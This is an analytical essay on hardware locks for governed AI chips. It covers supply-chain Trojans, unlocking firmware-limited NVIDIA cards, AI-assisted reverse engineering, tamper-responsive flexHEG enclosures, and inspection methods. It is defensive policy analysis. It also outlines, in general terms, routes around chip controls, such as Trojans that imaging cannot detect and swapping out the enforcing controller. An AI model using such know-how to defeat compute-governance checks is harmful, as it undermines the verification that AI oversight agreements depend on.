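An attacker inside the supply chain can weaken a chip's lock before the chip is made by inserting a hardware Trojan, a hidden, malicious change to the circuit. For example, a Trojan could make the license check accept a secret number. Fabs print each layer of a chip from a master pattern called a mask, so a change to the design or the mask appears in every chip they print from it. For this reason, Ansari worries more about supply-chain attacks than about laboratory work.

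NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Modern chips contain many ready-made circuit blocks from outside suppliers, and a state might find it easier to infiltrate one of those suppliers than NVIDIA or TSMC. An attacker could also add or swap a component during packaging, when a company joins the finished silicon to its memory.

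Consumer DRM offers little guidance on state adversaries, because the people attacking consoles had no access to chip factories. Today's commercial protections don't help much either. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing relies on, depend on the manufacturer being honest.

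Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in 1,000 finished devices and imaging some of them in detail. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. The chance is only 10% for a batch of 100 but over 99.99% for a batch of 10,000, so the method works best against large attacks. As with data center inspections, the chance of detection is lower if some altered chips look normal. If inspectors recognized only a tenth of the altered chips they examined, their chance of detecting the batch of 10,000 would fall to 63%.

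They would also assign chips to customers at random. If a manufacturer shipped a million chips, a customer who bought 10,000 of them would get only about ten from an altered batch of 1,000. To get a useful number of weakened chips, a state would have to alter most of the production run, and then almost any sample would include some. Catching the attack would depend on how well inspectors could compare a chip with its intended design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no existing countermeasure is sufficient alone and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

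Supply-chain attacks also have drawbacks for the attacker. A state has to plan far ahead, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and the attack doesn't help with chips the state already has. To weaken the chips it most wants, China would have to get into American and Taiwanese companies or their suppliers. If investigators found the change, China could lose its method and its people inside the company.

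### Replacing the controlled part

A state with its own fabs might try to keep the valuable part of a chip and replace the part that enforces the rules. This is most plausible if the enforcement mechanism is in a separate security processor on the circuit board. Chinese repair shops already salvage components from dead boards, so a state could try mounting the GPU on a new board with its own controller. Rohlf notes that building the mechanism into the GPU's silicon would make physical attacks harder but use space that could hold more computing cores.

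Petrie suggests putting some security blocks inside the memory stacks beside the GPU, where they are hard to reach. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei is developing its own memory, so China might eventually be able to make replacement stacks. But technicians would have to swap the stacks on every chip without damaging the GPU.

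A fab cannot reprint part of a finished chip. To remove a lock built into the GPU, the state would have to copy the whole design without the lock and manufacture the copy. Chinese fabs cannot yet pack transistors as densely as TSMC, so a Chinese-made copy of an advanced NVIDIA chip would be larger or slower than the original. A country that could make good copies could also make good chips of its own design, and would have much less use for locked ones.

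### How many chips China makes

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce a quarter as many AI chips as NVIDIA in 2026. Their performance figures make the gap much wider:

| | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | about 6 million |
| Chip used for comparison | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Performance, where an H100 is 1 | 0.5 | about 3.5 |
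| Total output, in H100 equivalents | about 750,000 | roughly 20 million |

The older Ascend 910C rates slightly higher, at about 60% of an H100, in Rahman's comparison of 16-bit arithmetic. Either way, Huawei's best chips are weaker than the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

Shipment figures from IDC, a market research company, are consistent with the estimate of Huawei's volume. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites IDC figures showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, while NVIDIA shipped 678,000, down 44%. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together shipped about 390,000, so Chinese production does not depend on Huawei alone.

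*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is also exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If it had chips to spare, buyers there would also have an alternative to governed American chips.

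Somala and Bye nevertheless expect Huawei to remain about four years behind NVIDIA through 2030. US export controls restrict China's access to the machines that print the densest chips, and Chinese substitutes will probably not be ready before then. The gap is also visible in data centers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

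Domestic production makes a lock on American chips less effective, but China still has a strong reason to break one. By Somala and Bye's figures, 100,000 B300s could do as much work as 700,000 Ascend 950s, which is nearly half of Huawei's output for 2026. As long as Huawei cannot meet demand, spending more money would not quickly produce that many extra chips.

### Older chips without controls

Even a perfect lock on new chips would leave existing ones unrestricted. Besides smuggling and renting NVIDIA's chips, Chinese companies stockpiled them before export restrictions took effect, as Gupta and colleagues described in 2024. If a law requiring locks gave manufacturers two years to comply, buyers who expected to be restricted could likewise stockpile unlocked chips before the deadline.

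Rapid growth in computing power makes old chips less important. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued and every chip made from today had a lock, unlocked chips would make up about 30% of the world's capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three.

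These percentages are too optimistic. The locks are not ready, and if engineers took three years to develop them, unlocked capacity would grow about 36-fold in the meantime. In China, many of the new chips would come from domestic companies and have no lock. Old chips also keep working. In a few years, a million unlocked H100s would be a small part of the world's capacity, but they could still complete any training run they can complete today.

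Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based largely on manufacturers' records. Owners would then register their chips and return some to have controls added. They expect the census to find most of the chips, because fairly few companies hold them in large data centers. But governments could pressure companies to falsify their records, and nobody could prove that a country had no secret data center.

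*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-proof chips are one to five years away. It finds that some protections could be added to existing chips during temporary physical access, while others would require new chips. Both methods need the owner's cooperation, so they could work among allies or treaty members but not on chips that a hostile state wants to keep unlocked. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no mechanism could stop a country with its own fabs from going back to making chips without controls.

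### Breaking the lock openly

An attacker may go ahead with an attack even if it can't be hidden. CNAS would call this an openly adversarial context, and Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips as the most demanding case for his design. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets an even stricter standard, which no AI chip yet meets. It calls for a lock with no technically viable way around it, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering.

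Many proponents accept locks that a state could break, as long as others can detect it, because breaking one would reveal the state's intentions. Aarne and Petrie assume that other countries can deter detectable attacks by threatening to retaliate, for example with sanctions or a ban on further chip sales. This is a serious threat to a country that relies on imports. If the world's computing power keeps growing at its current rate, a country that received no new chips would lose about 70% of its share in a year. The threat would have little effect on a country that has already lost access to the best chips, or on a smuggler's customer who was never supposed to have them. Aarne and Petrie concede that the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to pressure.

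Other countries also have to act on the signal in time. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than two weeks later. This was a clear warning, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. With AI chips, governments would have less time, because a three-month training run could finish before they had agreed on sanctions. The signal might also be less clear, because a country whose chips stopped requesting licenses could blame a power failure or maintenance. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips record when they are switched off, so that inspectors can ask for an explanation.

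Proponents also argue that a lock only needs to make unlocking more expensive than getting computing power elsewhere. That is hard to do for NVIDIA's newer chips because the alternatives are so expensive. If Huawei's Ascend 950 cost $26,000, the same as the older 910C, matching one B300 would take about $182,000 worth of them. A state that already had the B300 could spend up to that much on unlocking it, or more while Huawei's chips are scarce. Thousands of separate circuit edits could plausibly cost that much per chip, but a class break would not.

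This limit would fall as Chinese chips improved. If a later Ascend chip at the same price could do half the work of a B300, the state would have no reason to spend more than $52,000 on unlocking a B300. A lock that was too weak in 2026 could then be too expensive to be worth breaking, but it would also restrict the state much less, because Huawei could supply the same computing power.

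## The missing community of hobbyist attackers

Hobbyists did much of the work of breaking the protections on consoles and phones. They usually worked for free and shared their methods openly. Data-center accelerators have hardly any such community. Owners of governed AI chips would therefore find fewer ready-made tools to download, although states can hire professionals to attack the chips. Manufacturers would also hear about fewer flaws.

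### Why enthusiasts leave accelerators alone

Game consoles cost a few hundred dollars, run from a wall socket and are in millions of homes. Unlocking one lets the owner run homemade programs, install Linux or play pirated games, and the first person to unlock a model earns a reputation among other hackers.

An AI accelerator offers amateurs almost none of what draws them to a game console. One H100 costs as much as 60 consoles, and companies buy most of them in complete servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than five American wall sockets can supply, and its fans are too loud for a living room. There is also little to unlock, because an H100 already runs any program its owner writes. Someone who only wants to try one can rent it for a few dollars an hour. A lock that enforced export controls would give a hobbyist in California no new reason to attack the chip.

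Accelerators reach enthusiasts eventually. NVIDIA launched the V100 in 2017, and it once cost more than $10,000. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s V100, An 8-Year Old GPU, Now Sells for $100* reports that the main obstacle to using one is now its server socket, which no ordinary PC has. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) describes a hobbyist who bought an adapter for another $100 and 3D-printed a part to cool the chip. The V100 generated text faster than a more recent gaming card, and the hobbyist did not have to break any lock to use it.

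If the H100 loses value at the same rate, hobbyists will be able to afford one around 2031, about nine years after its launch. That is longer than the six-year service life assumed earlier. Newer chips will also be harder to run at home, since current Blackwell chips draw more than a kilowatt, compared with 250 watts for the V100.

### What enthusiasts and workshops have done to NVIDIA's cards

Gaming cards get much more attention because they are cheap, common and deliberately limited. NVIDIA reserves some functions for its professional products, so unlocking a gaming card can save its owner thousands of dollars.

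One reserved function is direct communication between cards. Without it, data moving between GPUs has to pass through the computer's main processor and memory. Gupta and colleagues report that the startup Tiny Corp. restored the function on the RTX 4090 in 2024, where only the driver had been blocking it. They thought the change could make Chinese data centers built from gaming cards more effective.

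Volunteers still maintain a modified driver, but its benefits vary. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026) reports a gain of 10% to 30% on two RTX 3090s, though part of that came from other tuning. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a forum post about a similar test on newer cards, reports a gain of only about 2.7%.

In October 2026, enthusiasts removed a limit on NVIDIA's gaming cards. The limit makes the cards perform one common type of AI calculation at half speed, while workstation cards built on the same chips run it at full speed. According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power* (2026), one programmer published a free tool for the RTX 30 series, and others adapted it to the 20 and 40 series. The original developer measured an 80% gain in one kind of arithmetic on an RTX 3090 Ti, and an independent owner measured gains of 12% to 34% on an RTX 4090. Chatbots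 hardly generate text any faster, because memory speed limits them, but fine-tuning and image generation should benefit more.

Chinese workshops have turned another modification into a business. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how they double the RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes using a replacement circuit board and leaked, modified firmware. The parts cost about $430. A card bought at its original $1,599 price sells for around $3,320 after the upgrade, which leaves nearly $1,300 for labor and profit.

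A Chinese cloud company has offered similar cards for rent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads*, and TweakTown describes converted RTX 4080s as an established part of the secondhand market. Workshops are evidently willing to repeat the work on every card if each one earns enough to cover a technician's time. But moving a chip to a new board is far easier than editing the circuits inside it.

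The case closest to a governed AI chip involves the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA introduced in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. It contains the same silicon as the A100, the data-center accelerator that preceded the H100, but NVIDIA severely restricted its computing power and left only 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory usable. In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a German hacker conference in September, Krohn (2026) described restoring the card's full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory. The restrictions were in NVIDIA's firmware, and a flaw in that firmware allowed the researchers to remove them.

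### How much carries over to current accelerators

Most of these modifications would be useless on an H100, which already has direct communication and full-speed arithmetic. Its memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so a workshop can't simply add more.

The way NVIDIA enforced the limits is more relevant. Software alone removed both the block on direct communication and the half-speed limit, and anyone with a suitable card could copy that software, so these were class breaks. A HEM that capped an exported chip's speed or connections in a similar way would probably fail too. However, NVIDIA was only protecting the price difference between its products and may not have tried very hard.

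Gaming cards and accelerators also share technology. NVIDIA says its open driver works on chips from the 2018 Turing generation onward, including gaming cards, because it depends on a firmware processor introduced in that generation. The H100 has the same kind of processor. Somebody with a gaming card and the driver's published source code can therefore learn a good deal about how an H100 works, although the firmware remains closed.

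Academic researchers have used cheaper cards in this way. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports an attack that corrupts data in a GPU's memory to take control of the GPU and then the host computer. The researchers also found an error in how NVIDIA's driver handles messages from the firmware processor. They tested parts of the attack on several GPUs but demonstrated the full attack on only one. In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) described a related attack that succeeded on a workstation card despite the card's memory error correction.

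These attacks are a serious problem for a cloud company with untrustworthy customers. They would be less useful to an owner trying to unlock their own chips, because the owner already controls the computer and its driver. To remove an operating license, the owner needs a flaw in the chip's firmware or hardware.

The CMP 170HX had such a flaw. The H100 and later chips may not share it, but the case shows that enthusiasts can completely remove firmware restrictions from data-center silicon. The card lost its main use when Ethereum ended mining in 2022, which gave amateurs a reason to find it a new one. The full unlock became public four years later, but a well-funded owner could have started work on it in 2021.

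### What silence proves

Very few outsiders have examined some of these chips. *PAGE404* (2026), published in October, examines Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA main processor. Reviewers wrote that the paper seemed to be the first security analysis of that GPU, which NVIDIA had been producing since 2023. The researchers found weaknesses in the isolation between customers who share the GPU. The reviewers wanted a stronger demonstration, such as recovering a chatbot's input or output, and were unsure whether the attacks would work on other systems.

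Researchers also have to do a lot of preparation. To understand the messages they intercepted on the H100, Gu and colleagues had to extract the codes for 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's development kit. A large hobbyist community would probably have published a list of these codes already.

How much an absence of public breaks proves depends on how likely outsiders were to find and report a flaw. Suppose a chip's license check initially has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that outsiders have the same chance of reporting it each year:

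| Yearly chance of a report, if there is a flaw | Chance that a flaw goes unreported for six years | Chance of a flaw after six years without a report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 26% | 21% |
| 5% | 74% | 42% |
| 1% | 94% | 48% |

Nobody has measured these yearly chances, but a popular console probably belongs near the top of the table and a data-center accelerator near the bottom. In the last row, six years without a reported break barely changes the original estimate. The Xbox One's long resistance is better evidence of good security, because skilled people were trying to break it.

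Even a large community can take years to break a lock. The oldest cards with the half-speed limit went on sale in 2018, and millions of people owned cards with the limit, but no public tool removed it for eight years. That delay was weak evidence of a strong lock, because once somebody had unlocked one generation, other programmers adapted the tool to two more.

An attacker may know about a flaw that nobody has reported. If outsiders have a 5% chance of reporting the flaw each year, there is a 77% chance that it will still be unreported five years after the attacker finds it.

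The lack of a community does protect against attackers who depend on other people's tools, as many users of unofficial license servers for NVIDIA's virtual GPUs probably do. That protection is weaker if AI can help these attackers write their own tools.

### AI in place of volunteers

Decompiling a program means recreating readable source code from the finished product. Hobbyists decompile old games to modify them or run them on new machines, and the site decomp.dev tracked their progress. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, decided to close it in October because AI had broken the community side of the work. Decompiling a moderately sized game had previously taken several people years. Encounter wrote that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version that worked at a basic level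 on another machine.

Kicevski (2026) explains in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* that decomp.dev stopped accepting new projects and removed its public list but still tracks existing projects. Some other communities have given up altogether, according to McClure (2026) in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*.

Attacking an accelerator's firmware is harder than decompiling a game. Someone decompiling a game can check automatically whether the new source code compiles to exactly the original program, but someone looking for a flaw in a license check has to test possible attacks on a real chip. NVIDIA also encrypts some of its firmware, and reading a chip's permanent boot code may require a laboratory.

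AI reduces the labor of attacking a chip but does not supply the chips or the laboratory. It therefore helps an owner who already has thousands of accelerators more than a hobbyist who has none. This will probably lead to more private attacks on governed chips without a matching increase in public warnings.

In the earlier example, an owner of 10,000 chips spent $20 million finding an attack. If AI reduced that to $2 million, the total cost of a class break would fall from $20.5 million to $2.5 million. The cost of a per-chip attack would fall only from $310 million to $292 million, because most of it comes from physical work and ruined chips. The change would be largest for small owners. For an owner of 800 chips, a class break would cost about 9% of what the chips were worth instead of 84%. Cheaper research therefore makes it more important that an attack still requires physical work on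 each chip.

Manufacturers can use AI too, and they have the complete design, which an attacker would have to reconstruct. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated AI system that examined one module of a small accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The system identified a missing access check and wrote tests for it. In a simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator.

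This may not be a vulnerability in a finished product, since another part of the chip could block such requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues stress that engineers must confirm an AI system's findings with simulation or mathematical proof.

These checks help a manufacturer most before production, when it can still change the circuits and the permanent boot code. AI could therefore make the next generation of chips considerably safer while making the millions already in data centers easier to attack.

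### Paying people to look

Besides its public prize for finding flaws in existing AI chips, CNAS proposed that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up bug bounties and red teams for on-chip mechanisms. A bug bounty rewards anyone who reports a flaw, and a red team is a group of experts hired to attack a system.

Prize money would attract few people if they couldn't get a chip to work on. The sponsor might have to lend out chips and accept that researchers would ruin some of them. A hundred H100s would cost about $3 million, much less than a government could lose by relying on insecure chips.

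No plausible prize could exceed every attacker's offer, since someone with 10,000 locked chips worth $300 million might pay tens of millions of dollars for a class break. But many researchers would not sell an attack to a smuggler at any price, and a prize would give them a reason to study accelerators instead of phones.

A hired red team can work with source code and laboratory equipment that the public doesn't have. But if it finds nothing, the sponsor still has to judge how good the search was. Intel's two-week test of a DVD player program in the 1990s was too short to show that the program was secure.

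Engineers could measure how well a team searches by secretly planting flaws in the test version. If they planted ten, and the team found eight of those along with 12 genuine ones, the team probably found about 80% of the genuine flaws too, leaving about three undiscovered. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case more would remain. If the team found only two of the ten, the sponsor would know not to trust its report.

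Publishing the results is riskier for governed AI chips than for phones. Phone makers usually fix a flaw before researchers describe it in public, and most owners want the fix. The owner of a governed chip might use the description to unlock the chip. A bounty program could keep the details secret until new operating licenses had forced owners to update. For a flaw in permanent boot code, the program might have to keep the details secret until the chips were obsolete.

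## Chips that rival governments can both trust

A government that imposes a lock on foreign buyers can keep the lock's flaws secret, because it can do without the buyers' trust. When two rivals use a chip to verify an agreement, both must be able to trust it. Each relies on accurate reports from the chips in the other's data centers and runs the same kind of chip in its own. Each has to know that the other has no secret way around the mechanism, and that nobody can use the mechanism to spy on it or shut down its computers. Mutual verifiability means that each rival can confirm that the mechanism does what it should and nothing else.

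Consumer DRM offers no precedent for a chip that rival governments can both trust. Microsoft designed the Xbox One's security for its own purposes and could keep the details secret. The DVD came slightly closer, since film studios had to trust the companies that made players, but the studios could rely on contracts and courts. Neither industry had to convince likely attackers that its lock was harmless. The history of DRM is therefore useful evidence of how long locks last, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a hostile government would agree to install one.

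### The H20 dispute

Suspicion of foreign chips is already affecting sales. On July 31, 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let NVIDIA resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

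Within a week, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in reply that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." But Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and NVIDIA soon asked some suppliers to pause production. Beijing later held its AI companies back from buying more powerful chips that Washington had approved.

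China also wanted to help its own chipmakers, so the accusation may have been partly a pretext. NVIDIA's denial is very hard for outsiders to check because the company keeps much of its hardware design secret and encrypts some of its firmware. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* describes a similar dispute from 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted back doors in motherboards used by the US Department of Defense and others. The customers strongly denied it. According to the article, most reports of hardware back doors end this way, with an accusation and a denial.

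### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The best-known proposal for a chip that rivals could both trust is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early version. A series of three papers commissioned by the British research agency ARIA followed in April 2025.

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer whose design anyone could examine. It would work roughly as follows:

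1. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way into and out of the AI chip.
2. The guarantee processor checks whether the work is consistent with a particular claim, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation.
3. Guarantee processors on different chips exchange encrypted results, so that one claim can cover a run on thousands of chips.
4. The system signs a short certificate that the claim is true. The owner can give this to a rival without revealing the model or the data.

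The processor could also block work that broke a rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who would set the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Under an international agreement, the processor would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them, as with jointly signed licenses. It could require a signed update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived.

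That requirement would give the signers a switch, although not a hidden one. To limit the signers' power, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a cap on cluster size. A country whose rivals refused to sign an update could then still use its chips for smaller jobs. But nobody could withdraw the firmware containing those rules after discovering a flaw, so it would have to be simple enough for engineers to check extremely thoroughly.

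The chip would send nothing unless its owner had reviewed and approved it, to rule out secret surveillance. Owners could compile each update from published source code. The system should also work in a building with no outside connection.

### The enclosure

A government that only wants to verify what a rival has done needs tamper evidence. If it wants assurance about what the rival will do next, it needs tamper response, because otherwise the rival could openly break the enclosure and keep computing.

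*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes enclosures with a conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the chip has no power. If the enclosure detected interference, it would erase the chip's keys and could also permanently disable the chip with a voltage surge. In the overview paper's design, this system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

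False alarms would be expensive if they destroyed chips. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, an owner of 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each would lose ten chips a year, or $300,000. That is only 0.1% of the fleet's $300 million price, but a cooling failure that set off hundreds of enclosures at once would be far more serious, and a saboteur might cause such a failure.

Companies already sell strong enclosures for cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the latest version of the standard was not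 explicitly designed with state attackers in mind.

#### Heat, repairs and bandwidth

An AI accelerator is also much harder to enclose than a cryptographic device. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it, and an opening for coolant could admit an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or sealing a loop of liquid within the enclosure and transferring its heat through the wall.

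Enclosing a whole server or rack would be simpler to design, but technicians could not open it for repairs without breaking the seal. At the failure rate that Meta reported for its H100 cluster, a rack of 72 GPUs would have a hardware failure about once a month. At the much lower replacement rate in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the same rack would need a new GPU about once every three years. Manufacturers could install spare chips inside, but an attacker who got through the enclosure would reach all 72 GPUs at once.

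The enclosure's size also determines how much data has to cross its boundary. Someone outside could read or alter that data unless the system encrypted it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated how much of an H100's computing power the encryption would need:

| Contents of the enclosure | Data that leaves it | Maximum rate | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU without its memory | Traffic to memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | 11% |
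| GPU and its memory | Traffic to nearby GPUs | 900 gigabytes a second | 3% |
| Group of connected GPUs | Traffic to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs. The two authors guess that AI developers would ordinarily tolerate an added cost of 1% to 2%, and perhaps 5% to satisfy a regulation. Enclosing each GPU with its memory could therefore use up more than half of that 5%, not counting the price of the enclosure itself.

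#### Prototypes

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. A startup called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruiting post, jonathan h says its product prevents nanometer-scale changes to chips, but this is the company's description, not the result of an attack test. *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-resistant GPU module as a suggested project in July 2026.

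Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. On that estimate, a manufacturer starting in January 2027 would complete the change between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the hardware to existing accelerators would be faster, but attackers could more easily separate it from the accelerator.

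### Secrecy and openness

Hardware companies often use secrecy as a defense. Petrie and Aarne note that the makers of the top-rated enclosures publish little about how the enclosures work. Attackers must then spend time and money working out the design, as Gaasedelen had to with the Xbox One. Publishing the layout of a guarantee processor would show a laboratory which transistors to alter and let programmers look for mistakes before the first chip went on sale.

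Publishing a chip's design would help a state less than it would help smaller groups with no laboratory or spies, because a state can already photograph a few chips or steal the design. In return, the two governments and independent researchers could look for flaws while engineers could still correct them. This would help considerably with accelerators, which few outsiders have examined, provided the manufacturer waited for the reviews before making the chips.

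A published design can be secure if its security depends on keys rather than a secret layout. The main version of James Petrie's embedded off-switches stores only public keys, so it holds no secret that could leak.

A guarantee processor has to sign statements about itself with a private key, so even a fully published design needs an enclosure to protect that key. An off-switch needs only a public key, because it only checks other people's signatures.

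#### The elliptic-curve seeds

Publishing a design may not remove suspicion if its makers do not explain their choices. In 2000 the United States adopted a standard for digital signatures based on elliptic curves, a type of equation used in cryptography. The National Security Agency supplied seed numbers from which anyone could calculate the standard's curves using a published method. The method made it impractical to choose a curve first and then find a seed that produced it.

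But the NSA did not explain where the seeds had come from. If it had secretly known how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until it found one that produced such a curve. Some cryptographers suspected such a back door. Nobody could demonstrate one, but the published numbers were not enough to rule it out.

The question remained open for 26 years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years before, reproduced the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). A back door is now much less plausible, but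 governments negotiating over AI chips could not realistically wait 26 years for such reassurance.

Rival governments could avoid some of the problem by choosing numbers jointly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a "coin flip" between two rivals' devices. Each device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, which commits the device to its number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. If either side chose at random, the other could not control the result. Cankaya and colleagues designed this procedure for network traffic, but governments could also use it to choose the constants in a chip's signature system.

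### Comparing the silicon with the design

Even if both governments accept a published design, they still have to check that the factory built it without changes. An inspector can choose finished chips at random, grind them down from the back and photograph their circuits with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the published layout. The sampling formula used for data center inspections gives the number of chips to examine.

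This kind of imaging destroys the chips, so the inspector never examines the ones that go into service. Both governments have to trust the random selection and the laboratory. A government that used its own laboratory could trust the results, but its rival could dismiss any report of an altered chip as a lie. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion, considers testing laboratories by including some deliberately altered chips in their samples. It leaves open what to do if a laboratory misses one or reports an alteration in a chip that was supposed to be genuine. One suggestion was to do the analysis in public, like a vote recount.

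The images can also fail to show an alteration. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analyzed images of four chips from manufacturing generations between 90 and 28 nanometers. Chip designers build circuits from a library of small standard cells that each perform a simple function. In all four libraries, the researchers found cells with different functions that looked the same in the images. Most had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

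Swapping such cells could be enough for a serious attack. The researchers designed a back door that would give an attacker extra privileges on a small processor, using only swaps that the images would not reveal. One person with access to the design files at the factory could make the change. Their new comparison method did detect every swapped cell in the original test chips, where the swaps were less subtle.

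Designers can identify the look-alike cells in advance and leave them out without making a chip much larger or slower. That would be a sensible rule for a guarantee processor, but it would not stop an attacker who altered the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts electricity. Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) describes research on making a Trojan this way, without adding circuits. Dorschel and colleagues say that some microscope techniques can reveal differences in dopants, but expect them to be expensive and difficult to use across an entire chip.

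Inspectors can also measure a working chip's power use and compare it with that of other chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes imaging as most suitable for a small set of suspect chips, and electrical measurements as better for screening large numbers. The measurements leave the chips usable, but they reveal less about where an alteration is and can produce false alarms. Inspectors could image a few chips and use electrical measurements to check whether the rest behave the same way.

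A guarantee processor on its own chip could use an older manufacturing process with larger features, which would make it easier to photograph. However, Petrie and Aarne think putting it on the accelerator's main chip would give the best security, because signals that never leave the silicon are harder for attackers to alter. The processor would then be a small published block inside a large secret design, with some of the smallest features that can be manufactured. Placing it there would better protect it from the chip's owner but make it harder for everyone else to verify.

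Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result on which two agree. A single dishonest manufacturer could not then falsify a certificate. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect, and owners could vary the configuration so that a Trojan planted at the factory would be unlikely to work.

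### The case against mutually trusted chips

Some researchers who want AI agreements to be verifiable think this approach is a mistake. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that a government will distrust any chip its own country did not make, even after inspecting it. An online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states can both trust.

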